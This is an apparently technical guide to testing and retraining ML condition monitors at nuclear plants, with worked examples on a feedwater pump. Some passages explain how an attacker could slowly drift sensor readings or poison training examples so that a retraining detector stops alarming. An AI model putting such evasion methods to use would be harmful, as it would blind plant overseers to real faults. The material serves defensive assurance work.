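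According to the NRC, plants have reported cyber incidents under the general rules for safety events (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) and security events (10 CFR 73.1200). The agency's proposed security rule would make this the normal practice, so a plant should check whether the rule has taken effect.

The final step is to restore the last known good version of the model. CISA advises owners to define a known good state in advance, so they can tell when to restore from a backup. The backup must date from before the intrusion, and staff should install it on a clean computer and test it on saved readings. In this case the model was not at fault, so restoring it would not help until someone corrected the scaling. A named person should decide when maintenance staff may rely on the monitor again.

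### The danger of retraining at once

If engineers retrained the model on readings taken after 2:10, it would learn that 520 kg/s goes with the other readings. The Sunday alarm would stop, but the reading would still be false and the plant would no longer have a warning of it.

*Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes intrusion detectors that retrain periodically on data that have drifted from the training data. If an attacker who controls some of the sensors changes their readings slowly enough to avoid an alarm, a detector that retrains automatically can learn to treat the false readings as normal without anyone noticing.

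Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the bearing temperature differs from its expected value by 5 °C, and an attacker shifts the reading by 2 °C a month. With a locked model, the alarm would go off after two and a half months. If the model is instead retrained every month, its expected value is the average of the previous month's readings. That average is half a month out of date at retraining and one and a half months out of date just before the next retraining. The reading therefore never differs from the expected value by more than 1.5 × 2 = 3 °C, and there is no alarm, although the reading is 24 °C wrong after a year. Slow wear in the bearing could go undetected in the same way.

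CISA recommends continuously updating models with new OT data to make them more precise and reduce false alarms. That advice is reasonable for ordinary drift, but it conflicts with the need to find out why the data changed. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data.

The plant can reconcile these aims by setting aside all data from an unexplained shift until staff have judged its cause. They can use the new flow readings taken after the recalibration because an independent meter confirmed them, but they should exclude the false readings that followed the Sunday shift. Engineers should also compare each new version's predictions with those of the first approved version, since small monthly changes can add up to 24 °C over a year without being noticed. The plant loses some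 weeks of early warnings while it waits, which is acceptable for a pump that still has its fixed alarms and inspections.

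## Why updating a learned model differs from patching software

When staff have found out why the pump monitor's behaviour changed and have set aside any false data, they can retrain the model. Installing the result looks like installing a patch, because a new file replaces an old one. But a patched program is mostly the same as before, while a retrained model may differ in every number it contains. The case for treating the two differently has four steps:

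1. A patch changes identifiable lines of code, and engineers can trace what those lines affect. Retraining can change the model's output for any input.
2. Test results for the old model therefore don't carry over to the new one.
3. Engineers can't always remove a flaw from a model at one place, as they can with a faulty line of code.
4. Retraining to correct one flaw can create others.

All four steps hold fairly well for neural networks, but there are exceptions on both sides.

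### How far engineers can trace a change

A patch normally can't change a program's output for an input that doesn't run any of the changed lines. Suppose a patch corrects the code that handles missing readings in the pump monitor. That code doesn't run when all 40 readings are present, so earlier tests with complete readings still count as evidence.

This reasoning fails if parts of the system affect each other in unexpected ways. At the Hatch plant, restarting one computer reset the data on another. Similarly, a patched library can alter a model's output without touching the model file, and a patch can slow down code that it doesn't change. Suppliers often deliver patches without the source code, so the plant can't check which lines changed. Old test results are therefore good evidence, but not proof, of how the system will behave after a patch.

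In a neural network, nearly every parameter contributes to nearly every answer, so an update that changes some parameters can affect the answer to almost any input. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete when an AI system adapts to new data. A locked model has this problem only when staff install a new version. They can reuse the old test cases, but they have to run them again.

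### Local changes in kernel regression

Some learned models are easier to trace. Kernel regression stores examples of normal operation and estimates a reading as a weighted average of the stored ones, weighting examples closest to current conditions most heavily. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008) lists five US plants, including Limerick and Salem, that had considered or were using software based on this method. J. Garvey, D. Garvey and colleagues (2007) evaluated the method on sensors for pressurizer level, reactor protection and steam generator level.

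With one input, the estimate is

estimate(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²).

For the feedwater pump, x is the present flow, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the flow and motor current in stored example i. The bandwidth h sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance.

Suppose the plant has stored two examples, a current of 45 amperes at 90% of full flow and 50 amperes at 100%. With a bandwidth of 5, the calculation at 96% flow is:

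weight of the first example = exp(−6²/50) = 0.487

weight of the second example = exp(−4²/50) = 0.726

estimate = (0.487 × 45 + 0.726 × 50) / (0.487 + 0.726) = 47.99 amperes

Staff then add a third example, 46 amperes at 95% flow. Its weight is exp(−1²/50) = 0.980, and the estimate becomes

(0.487 × 45 + 0.726 × 50 + 0.980 × 46) / (0.487 + 0.726 + 0.980) = 47.10 amperes.

The new example has 45% of the total weight, so the estimate moves 45% of the way from 47.99 to 46. Engineers can calculate this shift for any flow before they install the example. If the example turns out to be false, they can delete it and the estimate returns to exactly 47.99. Such an update is at least as easy to trace and undo as most patches.

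But some changes affect the whole model. With the two original examples, raising the bandwidth to 10 would change the estimate at 96% flow to 47.62 amperes and alter nearly every other estimate too. A monitor with 40 sensors uses all of them to calculate distance, so rescaling one sensor's readings changes the distance between a new set of readings and every stored example.

The method also works poorly far from its examples, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the stored values. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that researchers have validated on-line monitoring for plants at steady power, but that the literature has little on plants that vary their output to follow demand.

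### Why neural networks are harder to trace

A straight line fitted to the same examples uses the same parameters for every estimate, so one new example can change them all. With two examples, the line is current = 0.5 × flow. Adding the third changes the least-squares fit to current = 0.5 × flow − 0.5, which lowers every estimate by 0.5.

| Flow | Kernel regression, before and after (amperes) | Straight line, before and after (amperes) |
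|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45.00 → 45.01 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| 80% | 45.01 → 45.09 | 40.0 → 39.5 |
| 96% | 47.99 → 47.10 | 48.0 → 47.5 |

The new example at 95% flow hardly changes the kernel estimate at 70%, but it lowers the line by half an ampere everywhere. The drawback of the kernel method is that its estimates at low flow are less sensible than the line's.

A neural network shares parameters as the line does, but it has far more of them, and the effect of a change varies from input to input. For a small training step, the change in the output f for an input x is roughly

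Δf(x) ≈ Σ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) × Δθⱼ,

where Δθⱼ is the change in parameter j and the derivative is how sensitive the output is to that parameter. If the pump monitor is the small network with 1,660 parameters, the sum has 1,660 terms. Engineers can calculate it for one input, but they can't easily list all the inputs for which it is large. Retraining also takes many steps, after which the approximation may no longer hold. In practice they have to run both versions and compare the answers.

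Even retraining on the same data can produce a different network, because training usually starts from random parameters and can settle on different solutions. According to the NRC review, in 2007 the agency considered neural networks inherently nondeterministic and too unpredictable for key safety functions, such as checking sensor calibration. That objection is weaker for a locked network, which gives practically the same answer to the same input every time, but it still applies when one network is replaced with another.

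A plant could choose a model whose decisions are easier to trace, though it would perhaps be less accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a study of circulating water pumps, describes deep neural networks as the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the least accurate and the easiest to explain. Engineers can edit one branch of a decision tree without affecting inputs that follow other branches, although retraining the whole tree may change every branch.

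Dividing the model also helps. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest building AI systems from smaller modules, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the rest. If the pump had separate models for its bearings and its motor, staff could retrain the bearing model and leave the other unchanged. But separate models wouldn't capture some of the relationships between the bearing and motor readings.

### Forgetting earlier conditions

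A neural network that trains only on new data may get worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a pump monitor retrained only on summer readings might start giving false alarms in winter. This can happen even if the new data don't contradict the old, because training changes parameters that the model also uses for its winter estimates, without any winter readings to keep those estimates accurate.

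Roy, Talukder and Alam (2026), in *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems*, measured forgetting in an attack detector. Their data came from a test rig with a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment system, but no reactor. The detector was a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. It learned to detect attacks on the boiler, then the turbine, then the water system, and its F1 score on boiler attacks fell from 1.000 to 0.821.

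The researchers tried several remedies:

| Training method | Boiler F1 | Turbine F1 | Water F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.821 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered earlier | 0.814 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Synaptic intelligence, a similar penalty with a different measure of importance | 0.987 | 0.936 | 0.795 |
| Replay, which mixes in 500 stored samples from each earlier system | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
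| All three systems at once | 0.711 | 0.826 | 0.822 |

Synaptic intelligence preserved the old skill but made the network worse at learning the new one. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) calls this a lack of plasticity and also uses a form of replay to limit forgetting. For the pump monitor, replay would mean keeping readings from every season and power level and including them whenever staff retrain it. This is easy because the monitor's log takes up little space.

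Training on all the data at once did worst, which is surprising because it is the obvious way to avoid forgetting. Roy, Talukder and Alam think the fast turbine signals and slow water signals pulled the parameters in different directions. This effect may be specific to this kind of network, so the result doesn't show that training on all of a plant's data is a bad idea in general.

The result of retraining also depends on chance. In one run, replay combined with elastic weight consolidation produced no measurable forgetting and an average F1 of 0.979. Over three runs with different random starts, the average F1 was 0.949, and scores on earlier systems fell by an average of 0.035. If a supplier reports only one successful retraining, the result may be due to luck.

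### Negative flips

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old version handled correctly. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. Suppose the plant tests both versions on the same 10,000 cases. The old version makes 500 errors. The new one corrects 300 of them but introduces 200 negative flips, so it makes 400 errors in total.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
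|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

Staff can't detect the 200 negative flips from the rise in accuracy from 95% to 96%. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if the new version had introduced no errors and corrected 100, or introduced 400 and corrected all 500. To count the flips, staff have to compare the two versions case by case.

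The kind of error matters too. If the 300 corrected cases were false alarms and the 200 new errors are missed faults, the more accurate version is probably worse for the pump. Maintenance staff may also have learned which faults the monitor catches, and may keep relying on it for faults it now misses.

Studies calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of negative flips by the number of all cases, which gives 200/10,000 = 2% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 200/9,500 = 2.1%. The two rates are close here but would differ greatly if the old version were inaccurate. With the first definition, the change in accuracy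 is the rate of corrections minus the rate of negative flips, or 3% − 2% = 1%.

Malware detectors need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their programs. In the worst cases that Ghiani and colleagues tested, updated detectors missed 3% to 6% of the malware they had caught before the update. This could happen even when a detector's average performance improved.

Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and after each update the new version failed 17 to 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. These failures, called negative flips, occurred even though the new models were better on average. No signal, such as the new model's confidence, was the best predictor of flips for every task and update. On multiple-choice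 questions, flips were more likely where the old model had low confidence. This pattern was weak or absent on programming tasks, so a plant can't assume that checking borderline cases is enough.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, and that even confident answers can flip. For example, teaching the NRC researchers' pump model to recognise a leaking heat exchanger tube would add a seventh fault to the original six. Engineers should then retest the original six, especially the faults that look most like the leak.

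### Reducing negative flips

Training can penalise a new version for departing from the old one's correct answers. In the method that Ghiani and colleagues used, called positive congruent training, the quantity to minimise is

ordinary training error + λ × Σ [α + β × cᵢ] × ½ × (new outputᵢ − old outputᵢ)².

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old version got case i right and 0 otherwise. The factor α discourages any change, β adds protection for correct answers, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The method cut negative flips by up to half, usually with little loss of detection performance. But a strong penalty could preserve outdated behaviour, and the method protects only cases in the training data or similar to them.

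Other methods combine several models or choose between the old and new answers for each case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that limits the negative flip rate during training, and the limit may be zero. Even a limit of zero would apply only to the cases the developers have, so it couldn't guarantee anything about a new combination of readings.

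Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in one of the three examples they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the flips it repaired didn't clearly outweigh the correct new answers it lost. A plant could run two small models side by side, but it would have to maintain both and test the rule that chooses between them.

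### Locked, scheduled and continuous updating

A plant can keep its model locked, retrain it on a schedule or let it learn continuously in service. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) also distinguishes scheduled retraining from ad hoc retraining, which happens in response to a particular event. The choice determines how often the plant has to repeat its tests. It would test a locked model once and a model retrained quarterly four times a year. If the pump monitor learned from every reading, at one reading a minute, it would go through 525,600 versions a year, and each test result would be out of date within a minute.

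A locked model gets less accurate as the pump and its surroundings change. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, compared several policies on recordings from a test loop with the main parts of a pressurised water reactor and a heater in place of nuclear fuel. Their models forecast 77 temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities ten seconds ahead. The researchers tested them under two conditions missing from the original training data, one of which involved new cooling equipment.

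| Policy | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Locked model | 7.06 |
| Scheduled retraining in the background | 6.96 |
| Retraining and replacement under fixed rules | 6.54 |
| The same rules and background retraining, with AI agents reviewing every step | 5.72 |

The errors are averaged across quantities with different units, so the numbers are useful only for comparison. Scheduled retraining alone achieved almost nothing. Under the fixed rules, a replacement model had to have a lower average error and be no worse on several other measures, including its largest errors. The AI agents, which used language models, could recommend or veto changes but couldn't override the rules.

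After these updates, the mean error of the models chosen with the agents' help also fell on the original data, from 2.91 to 1.96. On average the models showed no forgetting, although the error rose for some of the 77 quantities.

This is fairly good evidence that a locked model can lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions and that careful updating can recover some of it. It is weaker evidence for any particular updating policy, because the policies' uncertainty ranges overlapped. Each test recording lasted less than an hour, and the software replaced models within that time, far too fast for nuclear plant staff to review each new version. Even under the best policy, error exceeded the researchers' warning limit about 36% of the time.

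The experiment didn't test the main security objection to continuous learning, which is that an attacker could feed the model false data. Suppose the third kernel example, 46 amperes at 95% flow, came from a falsified sensor. Storing it moves the model's estimate at that flow from 47.5 to 46.8 amperes and reduces the residual from 1.5 to 0.8. The NRC review advises retraining only after staff have fully investigated the situation and know why retraining is necessary, but adding examples is so easy in kernel regression that a plant may be tempted to do it automatically.

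*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes a compromise in which drift triggers retraining, but the new version replaces the old one only after doing better on old and new data, and then on live data. For the feedwater pump, the best policy is probably to lock the model and review it every few months and after any major work on the pump. Staff would retrain it only if a review found a reason. The model would sometimes be out of date, but the fixed alarms and inspections would still protect the pump.

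### When the model itself has a security flaw

Suppose a tester finds that certain false combinations of readings make the monitor report "normal" for a worn bearing. The supplier can't send a patch that corrects one faulty line, because the weakness comes from many parameters together. The plant has five choices:

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and add a compensating measure | The model and its test results stay the same | The flaw remains if the measure fails |
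| Filter the inputs | Staff can write and fully test a simple rule | The monitor gives no assessment in some genuine cases |
| Adjust the alarm threshold | Staff can count the effect on past data | More false alarms, or more missed faults |
| Retrain | May remove the weakness itself | Can change any answer and takes the most testing |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody relies on a wrong answer | The plant loses its early warnings |

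The best compensating measure is one that doesn't depend on the model, such as having a technician check the bearing every week with a handheld vibration meter. Restricting access to the sensors and the historian would also make it harder to feed the model false readings.

A filter would show "no assessment" whenever the readings match the suspicious pattern. It can withhold correct answers but can't make them wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* uses the same idea for a model that answers questions, and sets the filter's threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would withhold. Plant staff could count these by running the filter on last year's log. They should also treat repeated "no assessment" results as a reason to inspect the pump, because an attacker might trigger the filter on purpose to suppress the monitor's assessments.

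The effect of a new threshold is just as easy to calculate. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at an error score of 1.0 and the false combinations score about 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 would catch them. If 0.2% of last year's assessments scored between 0.85 and 1.0 while the pump was healthy, the change would add about 1,051 false alarms a year, or 20 a week. That is probably too many, and an attacker might still avoid detection with a combination that scores 0.8.

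The false combinations can be added to the training data with the correct answer, "inspect", but retraining may weaken the model against others. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that updated image-recognition models sometimes failed on crafted inputs that the old versions had resisted, even when the updated models were more robust on average. It proposes a training method that limits these new failures. The plant should therefore keep every crafted input that testers have found and test each new version on all of them.

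If the flaw comes from poisoned data, staff have to retrain the model from scratch on clean data. With kernel regression, they could delete the poisoned examples if they could identify them all.

For the pump monitor, a filter and a weekly vibration check would be a sensible first response, because staff could introduce both without changing the model. They could then retrain the model without rushing the tests. If an attacker might already be able to falsify the readings, or if nobody can describe the dangerous combinations well enough to write a filter, the plant should withdraw the monitor until a new version is ready.

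## Testing a retrained model before it returns to service

The pump monitor went out of service when a technician recalibrated the flow sensor, which had been reading 4% low. Engineers now have to retrain the model for the new calibration. Because retraining can change any of the model's outputs, they have to test the new version almost as thoroughly as the first. The table gives a possible procedure. A plant should set its own limits before anyone sees a test result.

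| Step | What staff do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the reason | Write down what changed and what the new version should do better | An independent measurement confirms the cause, and a named person approves the update |
| 2. Trace and screen the data | Match each stretch of data with calibration and maintenance records | No unexplained shifts; every season and power level is present |
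| 3. Train | Build the model on isolated computers from a read-only copy of the data | The log contains no unapproved change to data, code or settings |
| 4. Record | Save the data, code, library versions, settings and random starting values | A second engineer rebuilds the model and gets the same answers within tolerance |
| 5. Test on protected data | Run the finished model on data its developers have never seen | It meets the limits for false alarms and for each kind of fault |
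| 6. Compare versions | Run the old and new versions on the same cases | Fewer errors overall; no new missed fault that the fixed alarms and inspections would also miss |
| 7. Test on a replica | Feed recorded and simulated readings to a copy of the monitor's computer | Correct answers on time; "no assessment" when readings are missing or old |
| 8. Run in shadow | Run the new version on live data for 90 days without letting anyone act on it | Engineers can explain every disagreement with the old version |
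| 9. Sign and transfer | Sign the complete package and carry it in on scanned media | The signature is valid, and the fingerprint matches the tested file |
| 10. Install | Load the package and run saved cases through it | The same answers as on the replica |
| 11. Keep a way back | Store the old package and practise restoring it before step 10 | Staff restore a working version within an hour |

If engineers change the model after step 5, even by moving the alarm threshold, they have to repeat the tests from that step.

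### Training data and the sensor calibration precedent

US plants have used learned models to check sensors for decades, and the NRC's conditions for doing so are the nearest precedent for the pump monitor. Plants traditionally calibrate their safety instruments by hand at every refuelling outage, but fewer than 5% turn out to need correction, according to the first volume of the NRC's review of on-line monitoring, NUREG/CR-6895 (2006). In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research organisation, proposed using models to detect sensor drift while the plant runs. Technicians would calibrate a sensor when the model detected drift, and otherwise at least once every eight years.

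The NRC's staff objected that a model's estimate is less accurate than the reference signal in a hand calibration, that nobody can trace it to a measurement standard, and that it checks the sensor only at the plant's current operating point. In July 2000 they nevertheless accepted the general idea, subject to 14 requirements, without endorsing any particular algorithm. A plant has to put limits on the uncertainty of the model's estimates, apply nuclear quality assurance to the algorithm and its software, and control changes to both. It also has to run a full function test, using simulated signals of known accuracy, before first use and before each scheduled check.

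None of the 14 requirements deals specifically with training data or retraining. J.W. Hines and R. Seibert, who wrote the NRC review, give more detailed advice. Training data should be free of errors, cover the whole range in which the model will operate, and exclude data from drifting sensors and failing equipment. Engineers should look at the data themselves, since cleaning software finds outliers but tends to miss errors within the normal range. Hines and Seibert show that as few as two bad data points can spoil the model's predictions for a sensor.

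The plant's data historian can also introduce errors. Some historians save a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and later fill the gaps with straight lines. A model trained on this data learns from a smoother signal than it will receive in service.

If engineers used only readings taken since the flow sensor was recalibrated, they would have to wait a year to cover every season. They could instead multiply the old flow readings by 500/480, but this is correct only if the sensor read 4% low the whole time. If its error grew from zero to 4% over a year, the corrected readings would be right at the end of the year and 4% too high at the start. Engineers should therefore compare the corrected readings with another measurement, such as steam flow, before using them.

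When live readings move outside the range of the training data, Hines and Seibert advise checking that the plant is operating correctly before retraining. A retrained model may also need a new alarm limit. For sensor calibration, the largest acceptable residual is

limit = √[(drift + test equipment + calibration allowances)² − model uncertainty² − single-point penalty²].

The penalty covers the risk of checking a sensor at only one operating point. Suppose the allowances add up to 2.0% of the sensor's range and the penalty is 0.5%. If retraining raises the model's uncertainty from 0.8% to 1.2%, the limit on drift falls from 1.76% to 1.52%. A plant that kept the old limit could let a sensor drift further than its safety calculations allow.

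Test evidence can also go out of date when a supplier changes its product. One supplier's monitoring software had a full set of verification documents for version 1.4. The supplier then replaced the algorithm, and no such documents were available for the new version when Hines and Seibert wrote their review.

In July 2020 the supplier Analysis and Measurement Services asked the NRC to review a method for extending the calibration intervals of pressure transmitters. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes training a model offline on selected data from periods when the instruments were known to be well calibrated. Westinghouse tested its model on a real failure, in which one of four water level transmitters on a steam generator drifted. The model kept predicting the correct level, so the drift showed up as a residual. A simple average of the four would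 have been misleading, because the bad reading drifted towards the average. The result is encouraging, but one failure chosen by Westinghouse can't establish how often the model would miss others.

Dennis told the industry in 2025 that the 2000 evaluation and the review still inform the NRC's requirements for modern AI.

### York's assurance method

The 2006 review recommends dividing data into three sets, one for training the model, one for adjusting it and one for measuring its performance. A method from the University of York adds rules about who may see each set. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

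1. Define what the larger system needs from the model to be safe.
2. Turn those needs into measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of missed faults.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model independently.
6. Install it in the larger system and test the two together.

Each stage produces evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The first stage takes other protections into account. The pump also has fixed alarms and inspections, so the requirement for its model can be less demanding than if the model worked alone.

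In the third stage, engineers check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the pump monitor, they could check completeness by listing the 280 combinations of four seasons, five power levels, two pump arrangements and seven pump conditions (healthy or one of six faults). Many of these combinations will have no data. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps in their data, but they expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they don't make the system unsafe.

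The developers use one data set to build the model and a second to test candidate models. They never see the third, the verification data, which other people collect to try to make the model fail. If the developers saw a case the model got wrong, they could train a version that passed that case but still failed on similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues also want a log of how the verifiers kept the data hidden. For the more critical models, they suggest using a separate team or organisation.

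The method covers only the learned component, so someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. That seems excessive for a small advisory monitor, but a plant wouldn't have to redo all of it at every retraining. The requirements can usually stay the same, while the data checks, training log and test results have to be new.

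### How tests go wrong

The NRC's pump study illustrates how hard it is to design a convincing test. Villarreal and colleagues wanted to know whether models like theirs could support the regular in-service testing of pumps and valves. After training their detector and classifier, they tested the two together on 27 simulated hours of operation, with faults of 0.1% to 50% severity. The detector found all 27 faults, and the classifier identified each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile. Tested alone, the classifier was 99.92% accurate.

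**Test data can leak into training.** The 500 simulated severities of each fault were 0.1 percentage points apart. The researchers shuffled the results and used 80% of them for training. For a test case at 10.0% severity, there was therefore a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training data included the same fault at 9.9% or 10.1%. The classifier may have needed only to recognise a near copy. Keeping every case between 20% and 30% severity out of the training data, then testing on those cases, would have been a harder test.

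**People can tune a threshold on the test data.** The researchers first set the alarm threshold at the detector's largest error on its training data. This caused false alarms during normal operation, so they doubled the threshold, but they do not describe checking the new value on fresh runs. The first threshold may have been too low because the network had 251,783 parameters and only about 104,000 training readings. A network that large can fit its training data very closely and then make larger errors on new data.

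Choosing the best of many candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a model on 100 faults, and each version would miss 5% of faults in service. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version misses no more than one fault in the test. The engineers would report a miss rate of 1% or less for that version, although it would still miss 5% of faults in service.

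**Important faults may be missing from the training data.** Every fault in the classifier's training data began instantly, so Villarreal and colleagues couldn't predict how it would respond to a slower one, such as a worn bearing that may take months to fail. When they trained a new classifier that also covered the leaking heat exchanger tube, adding the leak affected what it learned about the original six faults. The detector couldn't distinguish the leak from normal operation. A plant that made this update and tested only overall accuracy might not find out which faults the classifier had become worse at identifying.

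**Neighbouring minutes aren't independent.** If the monitor is wrong at 10:00, it will probably be wrong at 10:01 too. When the correlation between one minute's error and the next is ρ, and it fades steadily with time, n minutes are worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.99, the 525,600 assessments in a year are worth only about 2,640, or seven a day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic. For a pump monitor it probably does, so engineers should count separate events, such as a start-up or a bearing fault, and keep all the data from one event in the same set.

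### Comparing the old and new versions

In the earlier example of 10,000 test cases, the new version corrected 300 of the old version's errors and introduced 200 negative flips. McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could easily be luck. It ignores the 9,500 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 500 cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

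(300 − 200)² / (300 + 200) = 10,000 / 500 = 20.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about once in 130,000 times. The improvement is therefore real, provided the cases are independent. If they came in groups of ten neighbouring minutes, with the same result for every minute in a group, the plant would have only 30 independent corrections and 20 independent new errors. The statistic would then be 10²/50 = 2, which could easily occur by chance.

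The test gives all errors equal weight, so engineers still have to review the consequences of all 200 new ones. At ten minutes each, this would take about 33 hours. Suppose a false alarm takes one hour of a technician's time and a missed fault is as bad as losing 1,000 hours. If the 300 corrected errors were all false alarms, correcting them saves 300 hours. If 199 of the new errors are false alarms and one is a missed fault, they waste the equivalent of 1,199 hours, so the more accurate version is worse overall.

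Engineers should look first at any fault that the new version misses and the old version would have caught. The new version may still be acceptable if a fixed alarm or the next inspection would find the fault in time. If nothing else would find it, the new version fails, however many false alarms it removes.

### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

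(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, a plant therefore needs about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. If one case fails, the plant needs about 47,000. The 27 successes in the NRC's pump study would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 10.5%, even if the runs were independent and typical of real faults.

The test cases also have to include faults, because 30,000 tests on a healthy pump can put an upper limit on the false alarm rate but provide no evidence about missed faults. If the pump has a real fault once every two years, collecting 30,000 faults would take 60,000 years, so most of the fault cases have to come from simulators or other plants. The reliability of the result then depends on how closely those cases resemble faults in this pump.

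*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate instead of an upper bound. It assumes that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, so the estimate after n tests with f failures is (f + 1)/(n + 2). With 30,000 tests and no failures, the estimate is about one in 30,000. That is about a third of the 95% bound, because the estimate is an average over the possible failure probabilities, and a cautious plant should use the bound.

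### Whether an AI component has a known failure probability

Nuclear safety analysis often uses failure probabilities, such as the chance that a pump won't start. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, so a plant may have to rely on conventional limits around the AI.

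Later research doesn't answer the regulators directly, but some of it bears on their claim. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's failure probability as the share of wrong answers it would give in the long run:

failure probability = Σ P(x) × wrong(x).

P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service, and wrong(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. With this definition, engineers can estimate or bound the probability of error by testing the model on a random sample of inputs, so the regulators' claim, taken literally, is too strong.

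In practice they are mostly right, because the estimate is valid only while P(x) stays the same, and a new fuel cycle or a hot summer changes it. An attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random. Random changes almost never exposed the weakness in the heat exchanger models described earlier, so random tests would not have given the probability of failure under attack.

Assessors also have to decide how much of the old version's record still counts after retraining. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. If an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous, the earlier record can reduce the amount of new evidence needed, and the paper proposes a conservative way to calculate by how much.

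*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that related work covers changes to the vehicle itself. A plant could use the same reasoning for a retrained model, but it would need evidence that the new version is no worse. An average improvement is weak evidence of this if the new version also makes 200 new errors, especially if they are concentrated in one kind of fault. It would be safer not to count the old version's record as evidence for any fault that the new version handles differently.

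### Testing on a replica and in shadow

Engineers use the replica to check what happens when a reading is missing, a sensor gets stuck or the computer restarts. They can also connect it to a plant simulator and try faults that are too dangerous or expensive to cause in a real pump. The simulated faults should include slow ones, since a model that detects a sudden failure may miss a gradual one by adapting its estimates to it.

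In shadow running, the new version gets the same live readings as the old one, but only the engineers testing it see its results. If maintenance staff saw an "inspect" result from the new version and repaired the pump, nobody could tell how the old version would have performed. The old pump model needs flow readings on the old calibration, so during the trial the software should multiply the flow by 480/500 before passing it to that model. Otherwise the two versions would disagree almost constantly because of the known calibration change.

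A 90-day trial includes 129,600 assessments and can expose problems that may not show up in stored data, such as late readings or two sensors in the wrong order. But it is a poor test of fault detection, because with one real fault every two years on average, the chance of any fault in 90 days is only about 12%. Engineers can partly make up for this by adding the pattern of a known fault to the shadow version's copy of the readings. They should use several faults and not tell the developers when each one will appear.

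By the 3/n rule, 90 independent days without a false alarm would still allow a true rate of about 12 false alarms a year. A cautious plant would therefore introduce the new version gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes research on self-driving cars that links each stage of deployment to the evidence so far, to keep exposure small while the evidence is weak. Technicians could inspect the pump's bearings monthly for the first three months and then return to the usual three-month interval.

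### Installation and rollback

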